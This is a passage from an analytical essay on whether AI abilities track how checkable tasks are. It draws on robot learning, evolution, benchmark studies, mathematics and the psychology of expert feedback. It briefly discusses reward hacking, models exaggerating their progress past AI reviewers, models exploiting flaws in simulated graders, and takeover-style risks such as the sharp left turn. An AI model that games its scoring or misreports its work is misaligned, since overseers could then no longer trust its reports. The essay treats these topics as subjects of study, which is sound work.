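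1. The robots attempt the task, sometimes with a person taking over to correct a mistake. People label each attempt as a success or a failure.
2. A second network learns to predict, from the camera images, how many steps remain until success.
3. The program labels each action according to whether it led to more progress than expected. The robot's model learns from good and bad actions, with the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" in its input. When it later performs the task, it gets the positive label.

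The prediction in step 2 turns the result at the end of an attempt into feedback on every action. If a robot drops a sleeve but then folds the shirt, the program can still mark the drop as a mistake. However, each action's label depends on a network's estimate of progress, and a person judges whether the whole attempt succeeded. That judgment is fairly reliable because anyone can see whether a shirt is folded.

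For T-shirts and shorts, each round used 300 attempts across four robots. Each attempt was limited to 200 seconds, so a round took at most about 17 hours of robot time, or about four hours per robot, not counting resetting the table. Two rounds raised the number of items folded per hour by 50 per cent. Box assembly needed 960 attempts a round, and output fell after the first round, then doubled after the second. On the hardest tasks, successes per hour more than doubled and failures fell by about half.

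The system made these large gains with little practice, partly because every task ended within ten minutes. It still needed people to label attempts, correct mistakes and reset the scene.

### The arithmetic of slow feedback

Many outcomes that people care about take much longer than folding a shirt. The table shows how many rounds fit into a year if each has to wait for the result of the last.

| Time per round | Example | Successive rounds a year |
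|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | A quick automatic check | 525,600 |
| 2 hours | Responses to Tab's suggestions | 4,380 |
| 5 hours | Responses to Composer | 1,752 |
| 3 months | Whether a sales strategy worked | 4 |

Suppose a useful behaviour appears in one attempt in a thousand, and each round of training doubles its odds. After about ten rounds, it will appear in half of all attempts. Those rounds take ten minutes if checking the results takes one minute per round, but two and a half years if each round has to wait three months for an outcome.

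Running many attempts at once gives a more reliable answer in each round, but it doesn't shorten the wait for results. A company that tried a hundred sales strategies in parallel would still have to wait three months before it could improve on the best one and test the new version.

A pass-or-fail result also contains little information. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the average information in its result, measured in bits, is

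$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Learning whether an attempt succeeded therefore provides 1 bit when the success rate is 50 per cent, but only about 0.08 bits on average when it is 1 per cent, because failure was already almost certain.

Luck further reduces the useful information in a result. Suppose a sound strategy succeeds 60 per cent of the time and an unsound one 40 per cent, and the two are equally likely at first. The result carries 1 bit of information about whether the strategy succeeded, but only about 0.03 bits about whether it was sound. A company would need around a hundred trials to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence.

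An experiment can produce detailed information, such as a full set of measurements, and a model can learn from it by predicting it or reading it. But if developers reduce the experiment to a single pass-or-fail result for reinforcement learning, most of that information doesn't affect the update.

### How evolution paid for it

Natural selection also depends on late and noisy results. It works anyway because every member of a population is a separate trial, all the trials run at once, and it has had billions of years. A variant that gives its carriers 1 per cent more offspring needs about 700 generations to spread from one in a thousand to half the population. That takes around ten days for bacteria that divide every 20 minutes, and nearly 3,000 years for wolves with four years between generations.

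The process also requires many deaths. In 1957 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated how many it takes to replace one variant with another. In a simple version, animals with the old variant die at a rate $s$ higher than the rest. When a share $p$ of the population has the new variant, the extra deaths per unit of time are $s(1-p)$ times the population size. Since $p$ changes at the rate $s\,p(1-p)$, the total, as a multiple of the population size, is

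$$\int s(1-p)\,dt=\int_{p_0}^{1}\frac{dp}{p}=\ln\frac{1}{p_0}$$

where $p_0$ is the share at the start. For a variant that begins at one in a thousand, the extra deaths add up to about seven times the population. The advantage $s$ cancels out, because weaker selection kills fewer animals per generation but takes more generations. Haldane's own estimate, for animals with two copies of each gene, was typically about 30 times the population. Later biologists objected that many of these animals would have died anyway, for instance because there were too few territories for them all.

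Developers can match natural selection's number of trials more easily than the time it allows for results to appear. Cursor's Tab handles 400 million requests a day, which is more trials than most animal populations could supply in a generation. But OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so a result that took three months would often arrive after the model that produced it had been replaced. The result might still be useful, but it would describe an older model's behaviour. The policy gradient needs attempts from the current model, which is why Cursor releases new versions so often.

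The deaths that drive natural selection are even harder to copy in AI training. A wolf that hunts badly starves, but when a model gives bad medical advice, the patient suffers. A hospital can't let a thousand versions of a model treat patients and keep the version whose patients survived. Doctors can test a promising treatment in a controlled trial, but they first use their judgement to screen out dangerous options.

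Silver and Sutton suggest that the wait for real-world results may make AI somewhat safer by slowing systems that improve themselves. A new drug, for example, has to go through trials that take time. But in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, an AI safety researcher, explains why even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that leave humans very little chance of competing with or controlling it. If he is right, slow outcomes would limit what a model can learn directly from the world, but might do little to limit how powerful it becomes.

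## How far ability follows checkability

The fourth premise is that language models are strongest where scoring is exact, above all in mathematics and programming. This is plausible to anyone who has seen a model prove a theorem and then exaggerate its progress on a long project. But the premise is hard to test, because tasks that are hard to score in training are also hard to score in an evaluation.

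### Measuring ability without an answer key

Suppose a model scores 90 per cent on a set of algebra problems and 60 per cent on a set of legal memos. It may be better at algebra, but the memos may also have been harder, or the lawyers may have marked them more strictly. Comparing the model with people on both tasks helps only if the marks for the memos are trustworthy.

A test can be easy to mark exactly and still not measure the ability it is meant to test. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that we lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. The interview also discusses Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. Anyone could check his answers by counting the taps, but the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans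 was responding to small movements his questioners made without noticing, and that he failed when the questioner didn't know the answer.

Researchers without an answer key often grade a model against experts' judgements. This limits what they can find, because the model loses marks when it is right and the experts are wrong. Suppose the experts judge 100 comparisons and all get the same 20 wrong. They agree with one another every time, but a model that is always right agrees with them only 80 per cent of the time, so it looks worse than any of them.

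Researchers can also judge ideas against later work. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the scientific literature up to 2025 and collected more than 90,000 research proposals from them. It scored each model by how closely its proposals matched what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of that work but were much further from its concrete approaches. This method doesn't rely on a panel's opinion, but it gives no credit for a good idea that nobody published in 2026, so the score partly measures how well a model predicts researchers' choices.

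A comparison within one field avoids some of these problems, since the subject stays the same and only the scoring changes. Programming allows the cleanest comparison, because both a test suite and a person can score the same code. Researchers can use the paired scoring described earlier, which was a way to catch reward hacking, to measure models here.

### The same code under two kinds of scoring

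*Research Update* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes a small comparison of this kind. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks that had taken the developers of two large open-source projects an average of 1.3 hours each. The model passed all the developers' tests, which it couldn't see, in 38 per cent of its attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 attempts by hand, including four that had passed, and judged none ready to use.

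The reviewers estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to fix each of the four attempts. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar faults. One didn't do its main job correctly even though it had passed. Four attempts are too few to estimate a rate, and the reviewers didn't work on the projects themselves.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is much stronger evidence. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it. Four maintainers, who decide what to merge in three projects, reviewed 296 changes written by five models. Each change was an attempt to fix a real software fault from SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark that scores fixes with tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a change.

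Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR also showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose changes were good enough on 34 per cent of the problems got an adjusted score of 50 per cent. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 percentage points below the test scores. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half the changes that passed the tests. Some of these were merely untidy, while others broke other code or failed to solve the problem.

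This gap doesn't by itself show that models are worse at the parts of the work that tests don't check. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests, so adding their review could only lower the score. The human baseline helps, but the comparison is unequal because human developers usually revise their work after feedback, while the models had one attempt. METR doesn't claim that models can't pass review, and thinks better instructions could resolve many of the problems.

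Some of the faults also have little to do with checkability. A program can check formatting almost perfectly, but the tests in the 2025 study didn't cover it. Part of the gap therefore exists because the tests left out things maintainers want, and developers could close that part with more automatic checks.

Tests can also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that the tests in a pull request may be too strict, because they were written to validate one particular change and not every correct solution. METR looked for such cases and found that tests had rejected acceptable work on only one of 27 problems, so overly strict tests probably didn't distort its result much.

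The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that many of the company's staff considered Claude's code worse than their own in late 2025 and roughly as good by mid-2026, though they don't all agree. These are the opinions of people who work for the company that sells the model. If they are right, Claude quickly got better at the part of programming that tests miss.

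### Proofs, promising ideas and understanding

In mathematics, Lean can check any finished formal proof. If models do better on some problems than on others, the checkability of the finished proof can't explain the difference, but the steps that lead to a proof might.

In August, a few days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major maths problems, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers (2026, *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*) looked for a pattern in what models had solved. Most of the famous problems required an example or a counterexample, an object with a surprising property. Models had also proved general statements, but most of those results were less impressive.

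Gowers rejects the explanation that models are suited to statements that begin "there exists", because almost any theorem can take that form. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes, which can be restated as "there exists a number $N$ such that every odd number above $N$ is the sum of three primes". But $N$ would not normally be called an example, since the difficulty lies in finding the primes.

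He suspects that the real pattern concerns how models search. They can draw on a great deal of mathematics and work very fast, so they can try many approaches that a person would dismiss as unlikely to work. Experts who read the solutions often say that the method was less novel than they first thought, and that the right specialist could have found it with a small hint.

People may keep an advantage over AI where a proof requires a long chain of choices. If each step offers ten options, six steps give a million paths and twelve give a trillion. A mathematician who can tell at each step that seven of the ten options are hopeless has only about 530,000 twelve-step paths left. Gowers calls this ability a "nose" for progress.

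A proof checker can't directly help with a half-formed idea, because there is no proof to check. When Gowers discussed open problems with ChatGPT, it often suggested approaches that sounded promising until he thought about them carefully. Its replies also described reductions of his question to a narrower one, but these impressed him less after five of them had led to no obvious progress.

Gowers's explanation is partly about how models are scored. Published proofs leave out the dead ends, so a model can't learn from them which directions to avoid. If training then rewards only a finished solution, it puts little pressure on a fast model to search efficiently. Gowers suggests penalising models for exploring too many dead ends and seeing whether they start to solve different kinds of problems. This would be a useful test of the whole argument because it would change the score but not the subject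 or the final check.

These are one mathematician's impressions, and he expected them to become outdated quickly. In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a theorem of the highest rank, so the pattern he began with is already weaker. It is harder to say whether the proof shows good mathematical instincts on Claude's part, because it is enormously long and Alpöge guided the work.

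In September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but they consider solving a problem only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding.

Lean scores the proxy, a proof's correctness, exactly but doesn't score understanding. If training follows the score, we should expect proofs that are correct but hard to learn from, and the Riemann proof fits that description so far. But the medallists were stating what mathematics is for, and didn't measure how well models explain their results. A model might explain a proof well if trained to.

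Evidence that mathematicians understand a proof does appear, but only later. Gowers mentions the cap-set problem, whose solution in 2016 used a method he would never have thought to try. A flurry of activity followed as other mathematicians learned what the method could do. If mathematicians start applying methods from AI-written proofs to their own problems, that will be better evidence of understanding than any rating of the proofs' clarity.

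### Simple questions about pictures

Exact scoring does not seem to be enough to make models strong. They still miscount the mugs in a photograph, even though the question has one right answer and a script can check the model's answer against it. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One asks how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

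The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, over repeated tries and close variants of a question, their average fell to 86 per cent. Some drop is unavoidable, since a model that is right 97 per cent of the time and makes independent errors gets four answers in a row right only 89 per cent of the time.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols.

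The researchers used a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the exam doesn't measure how often models fail in ordinary use. The 73 per cent figure also depends on how many questions involve pictures. Even so, all the questions had answers that were easy to check, and the errors were concentrated in one kind, so something other than checkability must explain that pattern.

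A defender of the premise could reply that developers have given models far more practice at algebra than at counting mugs. This may be true, but ability would then follow what developers chose to have models practise, and exact checks would matter because they make practice easier to provide. The difference could also have causes other than scoring, such as the way a network processes an image.

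### Research taste with and without a measured result

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found that the best model was more efficient than human experts at deciding which experiment to run next. We might have expected models to be poor at this, because it seems to be a matter of judgement.

The researchers separated the choice of experiments from the programming. The model under test describes an experiment in words. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code and reports the results, and the first model then decides what to try next. The first model can use up to 40 hours of computing on a single graphics processor. The eight tasks come from AI research and include choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The researchers also recruited 24 experts to work under the same limits, with at least two on each task, and used the best expert attempt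 at each as the human standard.

The efficiency multiplier compares the computing that experts and models need to reach the same score. If the best expert attempt takes 20 hours of computing and a model takes 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about one thirtieth of the experts' average cost. The leading models' multiplier has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, ignoring the computing used, has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of speeding up.

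Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks that were easy to verify and gave quick feedback, so this is a weaker counterexample to the fourth premise than it looks. Nobody can be sure in advance that an experiment is worth running, but a program can score its result. A task with an exact final score can therefore include decisions that are hard to check, and training on such scores might improve those decisions too.

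The contrast with Gowers's experience may come from how often feedback is available as a score. In TasteVal, every experiment returns numbers that help a model choose the next experiment, while a mathematician halfway through an unsuccessful proof usually gets no number.

Anthropic's TASTE benchmark tests research judgement without a measured result to check answers against. A model reads two proposals for AI safety research and picks the better one, and its choice is compared with experienced researchers' preferences. The best model matched those preferences 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for human researchers. The benchmark has only 92 comparisons, so 60 per cent is about two standard errors above guessing.

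In a LessWrong forum discussion of *TASTE*, a reader questioned whether this shows that models have worse judgement. The researchers behind the answer key had discussed and revised their ratings, while the models had no such opportunity. Before the discussion, the researchers had agreed with one another no better than chance. A respondent confirmed both points but argued that adjusting the models' reasoning effort was a more principled way to give them extra thought.

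Models thus beat experts where experiments had measured results and trailed them where the standard was expert opinion. We would expect this if the premise were true, but also if models were equally good at both, because nobody can outperform experts on a test of agreement with experts. The two benchmarks also differ in their tasks and in their best models. A fairer test would be to fund the proposals that models preferred and those that experts preferred, then compare the results of the research.

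### Forecasts that drew level

A forecast can be checked exactly, but the outcome may take months to arrive. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus, a forecasting site. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. Their lead was about as small in spring 2026 but had been 20 points a year before that. AFP reported that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September. No AI had previously won this contest, which is open to people and machines.

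Bots evidently caught up even though outcomes arrive late. Turtel and colleagues trained on thousands of questions that were already settled, which avoids the wait and averages out much of the luck.

We can't tell from these results how much of the improvement came from training on forecasts. The bots may have improved mainly because the underlying models became better at finding and weighing evidence. In that case, skills learned on other tasks carried over to forecasting. The fourth premise doesn't cover this kind of carryover, because it links ability on a task to the scoring of that same task.

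### One curve or two

The sharpest disagreement is over whether AI abilities are all improving along the same curve. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that every capability it can measure "has so far followed the same curve", including code quality and success on open-ended tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord disputed this, arguing that abilities whose results are hard to check follow a lower curve.

Anthropic's main figure is Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks its staff gave it, which reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions, counting one as successful if Claude had clearly done what the user wanted without needing corrections. This is a perceived result, because a user who doesn't notice that part of the work is missing won't ask for a correction, and Greenblatt found that AI reviewers often overlook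 exaggeration too. Better presentation alone is unlikely to explain such a large rise, but the 76 per cent figure may be too high.

A second test used 129 moments at which a researcher had made a poor decision. Each model saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A copy of Claude that knew how the session had ended then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It preferred the best model's step 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Knowing the ending helped the judge assess the researcher's step, but nobody had tried the model's. Because Anthropic chose these moments for the researcher's poor decisions, the percentages are a better measure of progress between models than of how models compare with people.

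Anthropic's graphs show only abilities it can measure, while the dispute is about abilities that nobody can score. Anthropic concedes that large gaps remain when Claude has to choose goals, including which problems are worth working on. Both sides can therefore agree that some abilities are behind, but they disagree about whether these are catching up, keeping pace or falling further back.

A gap measured in percentage points can't settle this. Suppose success on checkable tasks follows the S-shaped curve

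$$f(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

with $t$ in years, and success on hard-to-check tasks follows exactly the same curve one year later, $f(t-1)$.

| Time | Checkable tasks | Hard-to-check tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12% | 5% | 7 points |
| After 2.5 years | 62% | 38% | 24 points |
| After 5 years | 95% | 88% | 7 points |

The gap widens in the first half and closes in the second, while the lag stays at one year throughout. The curve for hard-to-check tasks is lower at any moment but has the same shape as the other curve, so Ord and Anthropic could both describe these data in their own terms.

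It would be more informative to ask how much later models reach a given level on the harder kind of task:

$$L(y)=t_{\text{hard}}(y)-t_{\text{exact}}(y)$$

Here $t(y)$ is the date at which models reach success rate $y$. If $L$ stays the same as $y$ rises, the hard-to-check abilities are improving as fast as the easy-to-check ones. If $L$ grows, the hard-to-check abilities are improving more slowly, and if they level off below $y$, $L$ is undefined. The two sets of tasks would have to be equally difficult for people, or $L$ would also measure the difference in difficulty.

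METR's study of maintainers comes closest to the data we would need. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only the best models of their time, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a difference. METR calls the evidence of a slower trend weak.

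Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change.

Some results support the claim that the chasm is growing. Ai2's *AstaBench update Spring 2026* (2026), which reports on a benchmark of scientific research tasks, found that progress since the previous year was uneven across categories, with large gains in writing and running code. The forecasting results are evidence against the claim, because a 20-point gap closed within a year on a task where each outcome is slow and noisy. The claim may be right about some open-ended work, but METR's numbers are too uncertain to support it, and Anthropic's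 depend too much on Claude's own verdicts to refute it.

### Predictions and results

The table takes the fourth premise in its simple form, that models do better the more exactly and quickly someone can score a task.

| Task | Prediction | Result | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software | Models do worse under maintainers' review than under tests | Maintainers would reject about half the changes that pass (METR) | Good, although programs could check some of the faults |
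| Research mathematics | Models are better at producing proofs than at sensing which ideas are promising | Gowers had this impression in August 2026 | Good, but it rests on impressions |
| Easy questions about pictures | Models make almost no errors, as with easy text | Visual perception caused 73% of errors (Kelly and colleagues) | Poor |
| Choosing experiments that a program scores | Models do well if the final score matters, badly if each choice needs its own check | The best model was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (Jaffe and Sherburn) | Good only if the final score is what matters |
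| Judging research proposals | Models do worse than experts | 60% agreement, against 77% for people (Anthropic) | Good, but experts set the standard |
| Forecasting | Late, noisy outcomes keep bots behind professionals | A statistical tie in summer 2026 (Wilson) | Poor |

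## Other differences that could make models uneven

Models still make mistakes when counting the mugs in a photograph, although a program can easily score the count. Forecasting bots have caught up with professionals, even though outcomes arrive late. So scoring can't be the only thing that determines what models are good at. Some of the other possible causes would make a model uneven even if every score it received were correct.

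### A small genome and a large network

Natural selection can't set the connections in a brain one by one. The human genome has about 3 billion DNA bases, and each is one of four kinds, so recording a base takes two bits. An adult brain has something like 100 trillion connections between neurons. Even if the whole genome encoded connections, it would have less than a ten-thousandth of a bit for each. The genome instead supplies a way of growing a brain that learns.

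| | Rough size |
|---|---|
| Human genome | 750 megabytes |
| The 8 per cent or so that selection appears to preserve | 60 megabytes |
| Parameters of Llama 3.1 405B, a model Meta released in 2024, at two bytes each | 810,000 megabytes |

Gradient training adjusts all 405 billion of those parameters directly. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, think that a narrow channel favours simple solutions much more strongly than gradient training does. They discuss the difference in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online material for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

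Addition shows why storage capacity might matter. A table with the sum of every pair of numbers below 1,000 has a million entries and takes up about 1.4 megabytes. The method taught in school needs only the hundred sums of single digits and a rule for carrying. A learner without room for the table has to find the method to add correctly, while one with plenty of room can store the table, get every sum of three-digit numbers right and then fail on four-digit numbers.

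Yudkowsky and Soares use friendship as an example. Our ancestors did better if others saw them as good friends, and genes that made them real friends were a compact way to achieve that. Instructions for faking friendship in every situation wouldn't fit in a genome. A network has room for an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it can learn to sound friendly without becoming a real friend.

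They also make a "wild guess" that the models of 2024 were mostly huge collections of fairly shallow memorised patterns. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, each with about four sequential operations, so it can take only about 500 steps in a row before it writes a token. To reason for longer, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. By August 2025 the two authors already found it harder to call the newest models shallow, and it is harder still now that models have solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics.

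A network with room to store a table of answers won't necessarily keep one. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained small networks on arithmetic tables with some of the entries missing. The networks first memorised the entries they saw. Long after their scores on those entries had become nearly perfect, some of the networks began to get the missing entries right too. This happened sooner with weight decay, which steadily pulls the parameters towards zero and discourages needlessly complicated solutions.

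The amount of information that natural selection can add to a genome per generation is also uncertain. Yudkowsky and Soares put it at a handful of bits. If half of the young survive to breed, selection makes one yes-or-no choice per animal, which is worth at most one bit. But the physicist David MacKay showed, in a simple model, that sexual reproduction can raise the limit to roughly the square root of the number of sites in the genome. With 100 million sites that matter, the limit would be 10,000 bits, which is still tiny beside the billions of parameters that a training program adjusts at every step.

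The bottleneck offers an alternative to the first premise as an explanation of why a wolf might be more evenly competent than a language model, because the wolf's genome had no room for a long list of special cases. If the bottleneck matters, we should expect networks to have gaps in every subject, including those where a program checks the answers. It doesn't explain why models would be better at mathematics than law, so it doesn't compete with scoring as an explanation of where models are strong.

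### What a generation learns

In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, AI researcher Quintin Pope gives a reason to compare training with a brain's learning rather than with natural selection. In most species, whatever an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only genetic changes pass to the next generation. Humans also use culture to pass on part of what they learn.

Pope estimates how much faster culture advances than the genome. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, one person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time natural selection makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the shared culture, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as the genome. The update rate and the fraction that enters the culture are both guesses, and the calculation assumes that a brain learns at least as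 much from one update as a species does from one generation. But if the result were a thousand times too high, culture would still advance about a hundred times as fast.

Pope wrote this to dispute a forecast known as the sharp left turn, in which an AI's abilities suddenly leap ahead and the methods for keeping it safe stop working. People who expect this often cite humans, whose abilities grew explosively while their genes barely changed. Pope replies that this growth came from ending an enormous waste, since the results of billions of learning steps in every brain had previously been lost. AI developers avoid this waste by putting most of their computing into one large network and keeping what it learns. Critics answer that a released model still can't build up knowledge for years on its own, as a community of scientists does, so a similar leap could still happen.

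Natural selection is a poor comparison for most of the work people give to language models. Writing is about 5,000 years old, or some 200 generations, and algebra is younger, so our ancestors were not selected for their ability to draft leases or factorise polynomials. A lawyer's competence comes from schooling, practice and centuries of other lawyers' work. Much of the feedback lawyers learn from is also a perceived result, such as an examiner's mark, a senior partner's corrections or the thanks of a client who couldn't judge the advice.

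Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that evolution may have given people a head start in seeing and moving (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*). But people are also reliable at mathematics and programming, he added, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared them. He inferred that people have a better way of learning than models do. If he is right, a model might need a thousand scored attempts where a student needs a handful, and poor feedback would hurt the model more.

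People also keep learning when their circumstances change. Pope objects to calling modern life a new environment into which evolution "deployed" a finished human. A child in a city has a fresh brain that learns from the city. A language model usually keeps the same parameters after release. An employee who mishandles a supplier's odd invoices on Monday can learn to handle them by Friday, but the model will repeat the mistake unless someone has put the correction in its instructions or notes.

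The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks that models' lack of basic learning abilities is a large part of the problem. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that it makes them less useful at work, although he also expects superintelligence by 2030. This explanation competes with the one based on scoring. If it is right, models will be weak wherever a job depends on the habits of one particular workplace, even if a program could check every result. The weakness should also shrink when models get better memories, with no change to any grader.

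### Human experts and their feedback

If poor feedback holds models back, it should hold people back too. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examined when experts' intuitions, or judgements made without deliberate reasoning, deserve trust. They started with opposing views. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions within seconds. Kahneman, during his military service in Israel, had predicted which recruits would make good officers. Reports from the training school showed that the predictions were little better than guesses, yet he and his colleagues felt just as confident about the next group.

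In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed on two requirements for reliable intuition. The situation must be regular enough that what an expert can observe now predicts what will happen, and the expert needs long practice with quick, clear feedback. Chess players, fire commanders and nurses who care for premature babies meet both requirements reasonably well. People who pick shares or predict distant political events don't, because little that they can observe predicts the outcome, and practice can't change that.

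They also recalled an early twentieth-century physician who was famous for recognising typhoid before the symptoms appeared. He felt his patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was giving them the disease. His predictions really did come true, but he learned the wrong lesson from them. Learning from outcomes is only safe if the learner hasn't overlooked some way in which their own actions produced them.

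Expertise can also be uneven within one profession. Kahneman and Klein mention auditors who are good at handling figures such as unpaid bills but worse at noticing signs of fraud. In a book two years later, Kahneman contrasted anaesthetists, who see within moments how a patient responds, with radiologists, who seldom find out what they missed. Language models seem to be uneven in much the same way.

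Later studies mostly support the two requirements. In 2014 Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald combined 88 studies of deliberate practice. The amount of practice accounted for about a quarter of the differences in performance in highly predictable activities, such as running, but only about a twentieth in the least predictable, such as handling an aircraft emergency. They did not compare the quality of feedback, so the result bears mainly on the first requirement.

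Psychotherapy provides better evidence about feedback. A therapist sees patients every week but rarely learns how they would have done with someone else, or how they are a year later. In 2016, Simon Goldberg and colleagues followed 170 therapists and more than 6,500 patients over about five years. On average, the therapists' results got very slightly worse as they gained experience, though some individuals improved. Another study by Goldberg and colleagues that year found that results improved a little each year at an agency that measured outcomes routinely and had its therapists practise on their weaknesses. The agency changed several things at once, so feedback may not explain all of the improvement.

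Forecasters can improve too, even on political questions. In a four-year tournament funded by US intelligence agencies, Welton Chang and colleagues found that less than an hour of training in probability improved accuracy by 6 to 11 per cent. The questions had deadlines and definite answers, and most closed within a year, so Kahneman and Klein's pessimism about long-range political forecasts may still be right.

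A general version of the scoring explanation is probably true of people as well as models. If so, it must be combined with one of the other explanations to account for why models fall behind people on hard-to-check work. Suppose good feedback raises a model to 95 on some scale and a human expert to 90, while poor feedback leaves both at 60. The model is uneven but never behind the expert. It would fall behind only if people got better feedback than the model on the same work or, as Sutskever believes, learned more from the little feedback they get.

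### Practice settings and real work

Developers can also build a practice setting that scores attempts correctly but responds to them differently than the real world would. Roboticists call the resulting loss of performance the sim-to-real gap. In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) applies the idea to office work. He starts with a robot that learned to walk in simulation and then, according to Figure, the company that built it, walked in the real world without any adjustment.

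Walking is a favourable case for simulation because the floor doesn't move. A hammer slips and twists in the hand, so a small error in the simulated friction can reward a grip that would fail in a workshop. Lee groups Go, programming and formal mathematics with walking because the same rules apply in training and in use. A program that runs in training will run the same way on a customer's computer. He argues that most office work is different because it involves people, whom nobody can simulate well. He therefore doubts that AI will cause massive disruption in other professions in 2027 or 2028.

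Small errors in a simulation add up over a long task. If each reply from a simulated client has a 98 per cent chance of being realistic, and the lapses are independent, only about 36 per cent of conversations with 50 replies will be realistic throughout. A model that trains on thousands of these conversations can learn to exploit the lapses.

However, the hammering example is weaker than it looks, because the clip that Lee shows comes from a 2017 experiment with a simulated hand. The hand that learned by trial and error holds the hammer awkwardly even in the simulation, so the clip doesn't show a loss from moving to the real world. Adding human demonstrations produced a more natural grip.

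Still, the realism of practice and the quality of the score really are separate matters, as a few tasks show.

| | A program can score the result | Scoring takes judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Practice closely resembles the real task** | Proving a formal theorem | Writing an essay |
| **Practice differs from the real task** | Hammering a nail, making a sale | Calming an angry client |

It is easy to check whether a nail is in the board or a customer has paid, so if models do badly at these tasks after practising them in simulation, bad scoring isn't the reason. Essays are harder for Lee's explanation to cover, because a model writes the same kind of essay in training as in use, and only the reader differs. But a grader that stands in for a reader is a sort of simulation, and its mistakes are a sim-to-real gap. Bad scoring and the sim-to-real gap therefore overlap a good deal as explanations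 for work meant to inform or persuade someone.

Some roboticists are more optimistic about simulation. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects robots to follow the same path as language models, with large-scale imitation first and reinforcement learning in simulation afterwards. The missing step, in his view, is reproducing the real world in the simulator, before transferring the skills learned there back to real robots. If that works for objects such as wine glasses and ropes, the gap in robotics could close quickly. A simulator of colleagues and clients would be much harder to build and test.

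The modest effect of AI outside programming and mathematics, which is part of what Lee wants to explain, may have little to do with ability. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan says he finds tools that research a question and write a report more useful than agents that shop on the web, because a flawed report does less harm than a wrong purchase. Suppose both kinds of tool succeed 95 per cent of the time. A good report saves two hours and a bad one wastes ten minutes, so the research tool saves almost two hours per report on average. The shopping agent saves ten minutes when it succeeds, but a wrong order takes four hours to sort out, so the agent wastes two and a half minutes per order on average.

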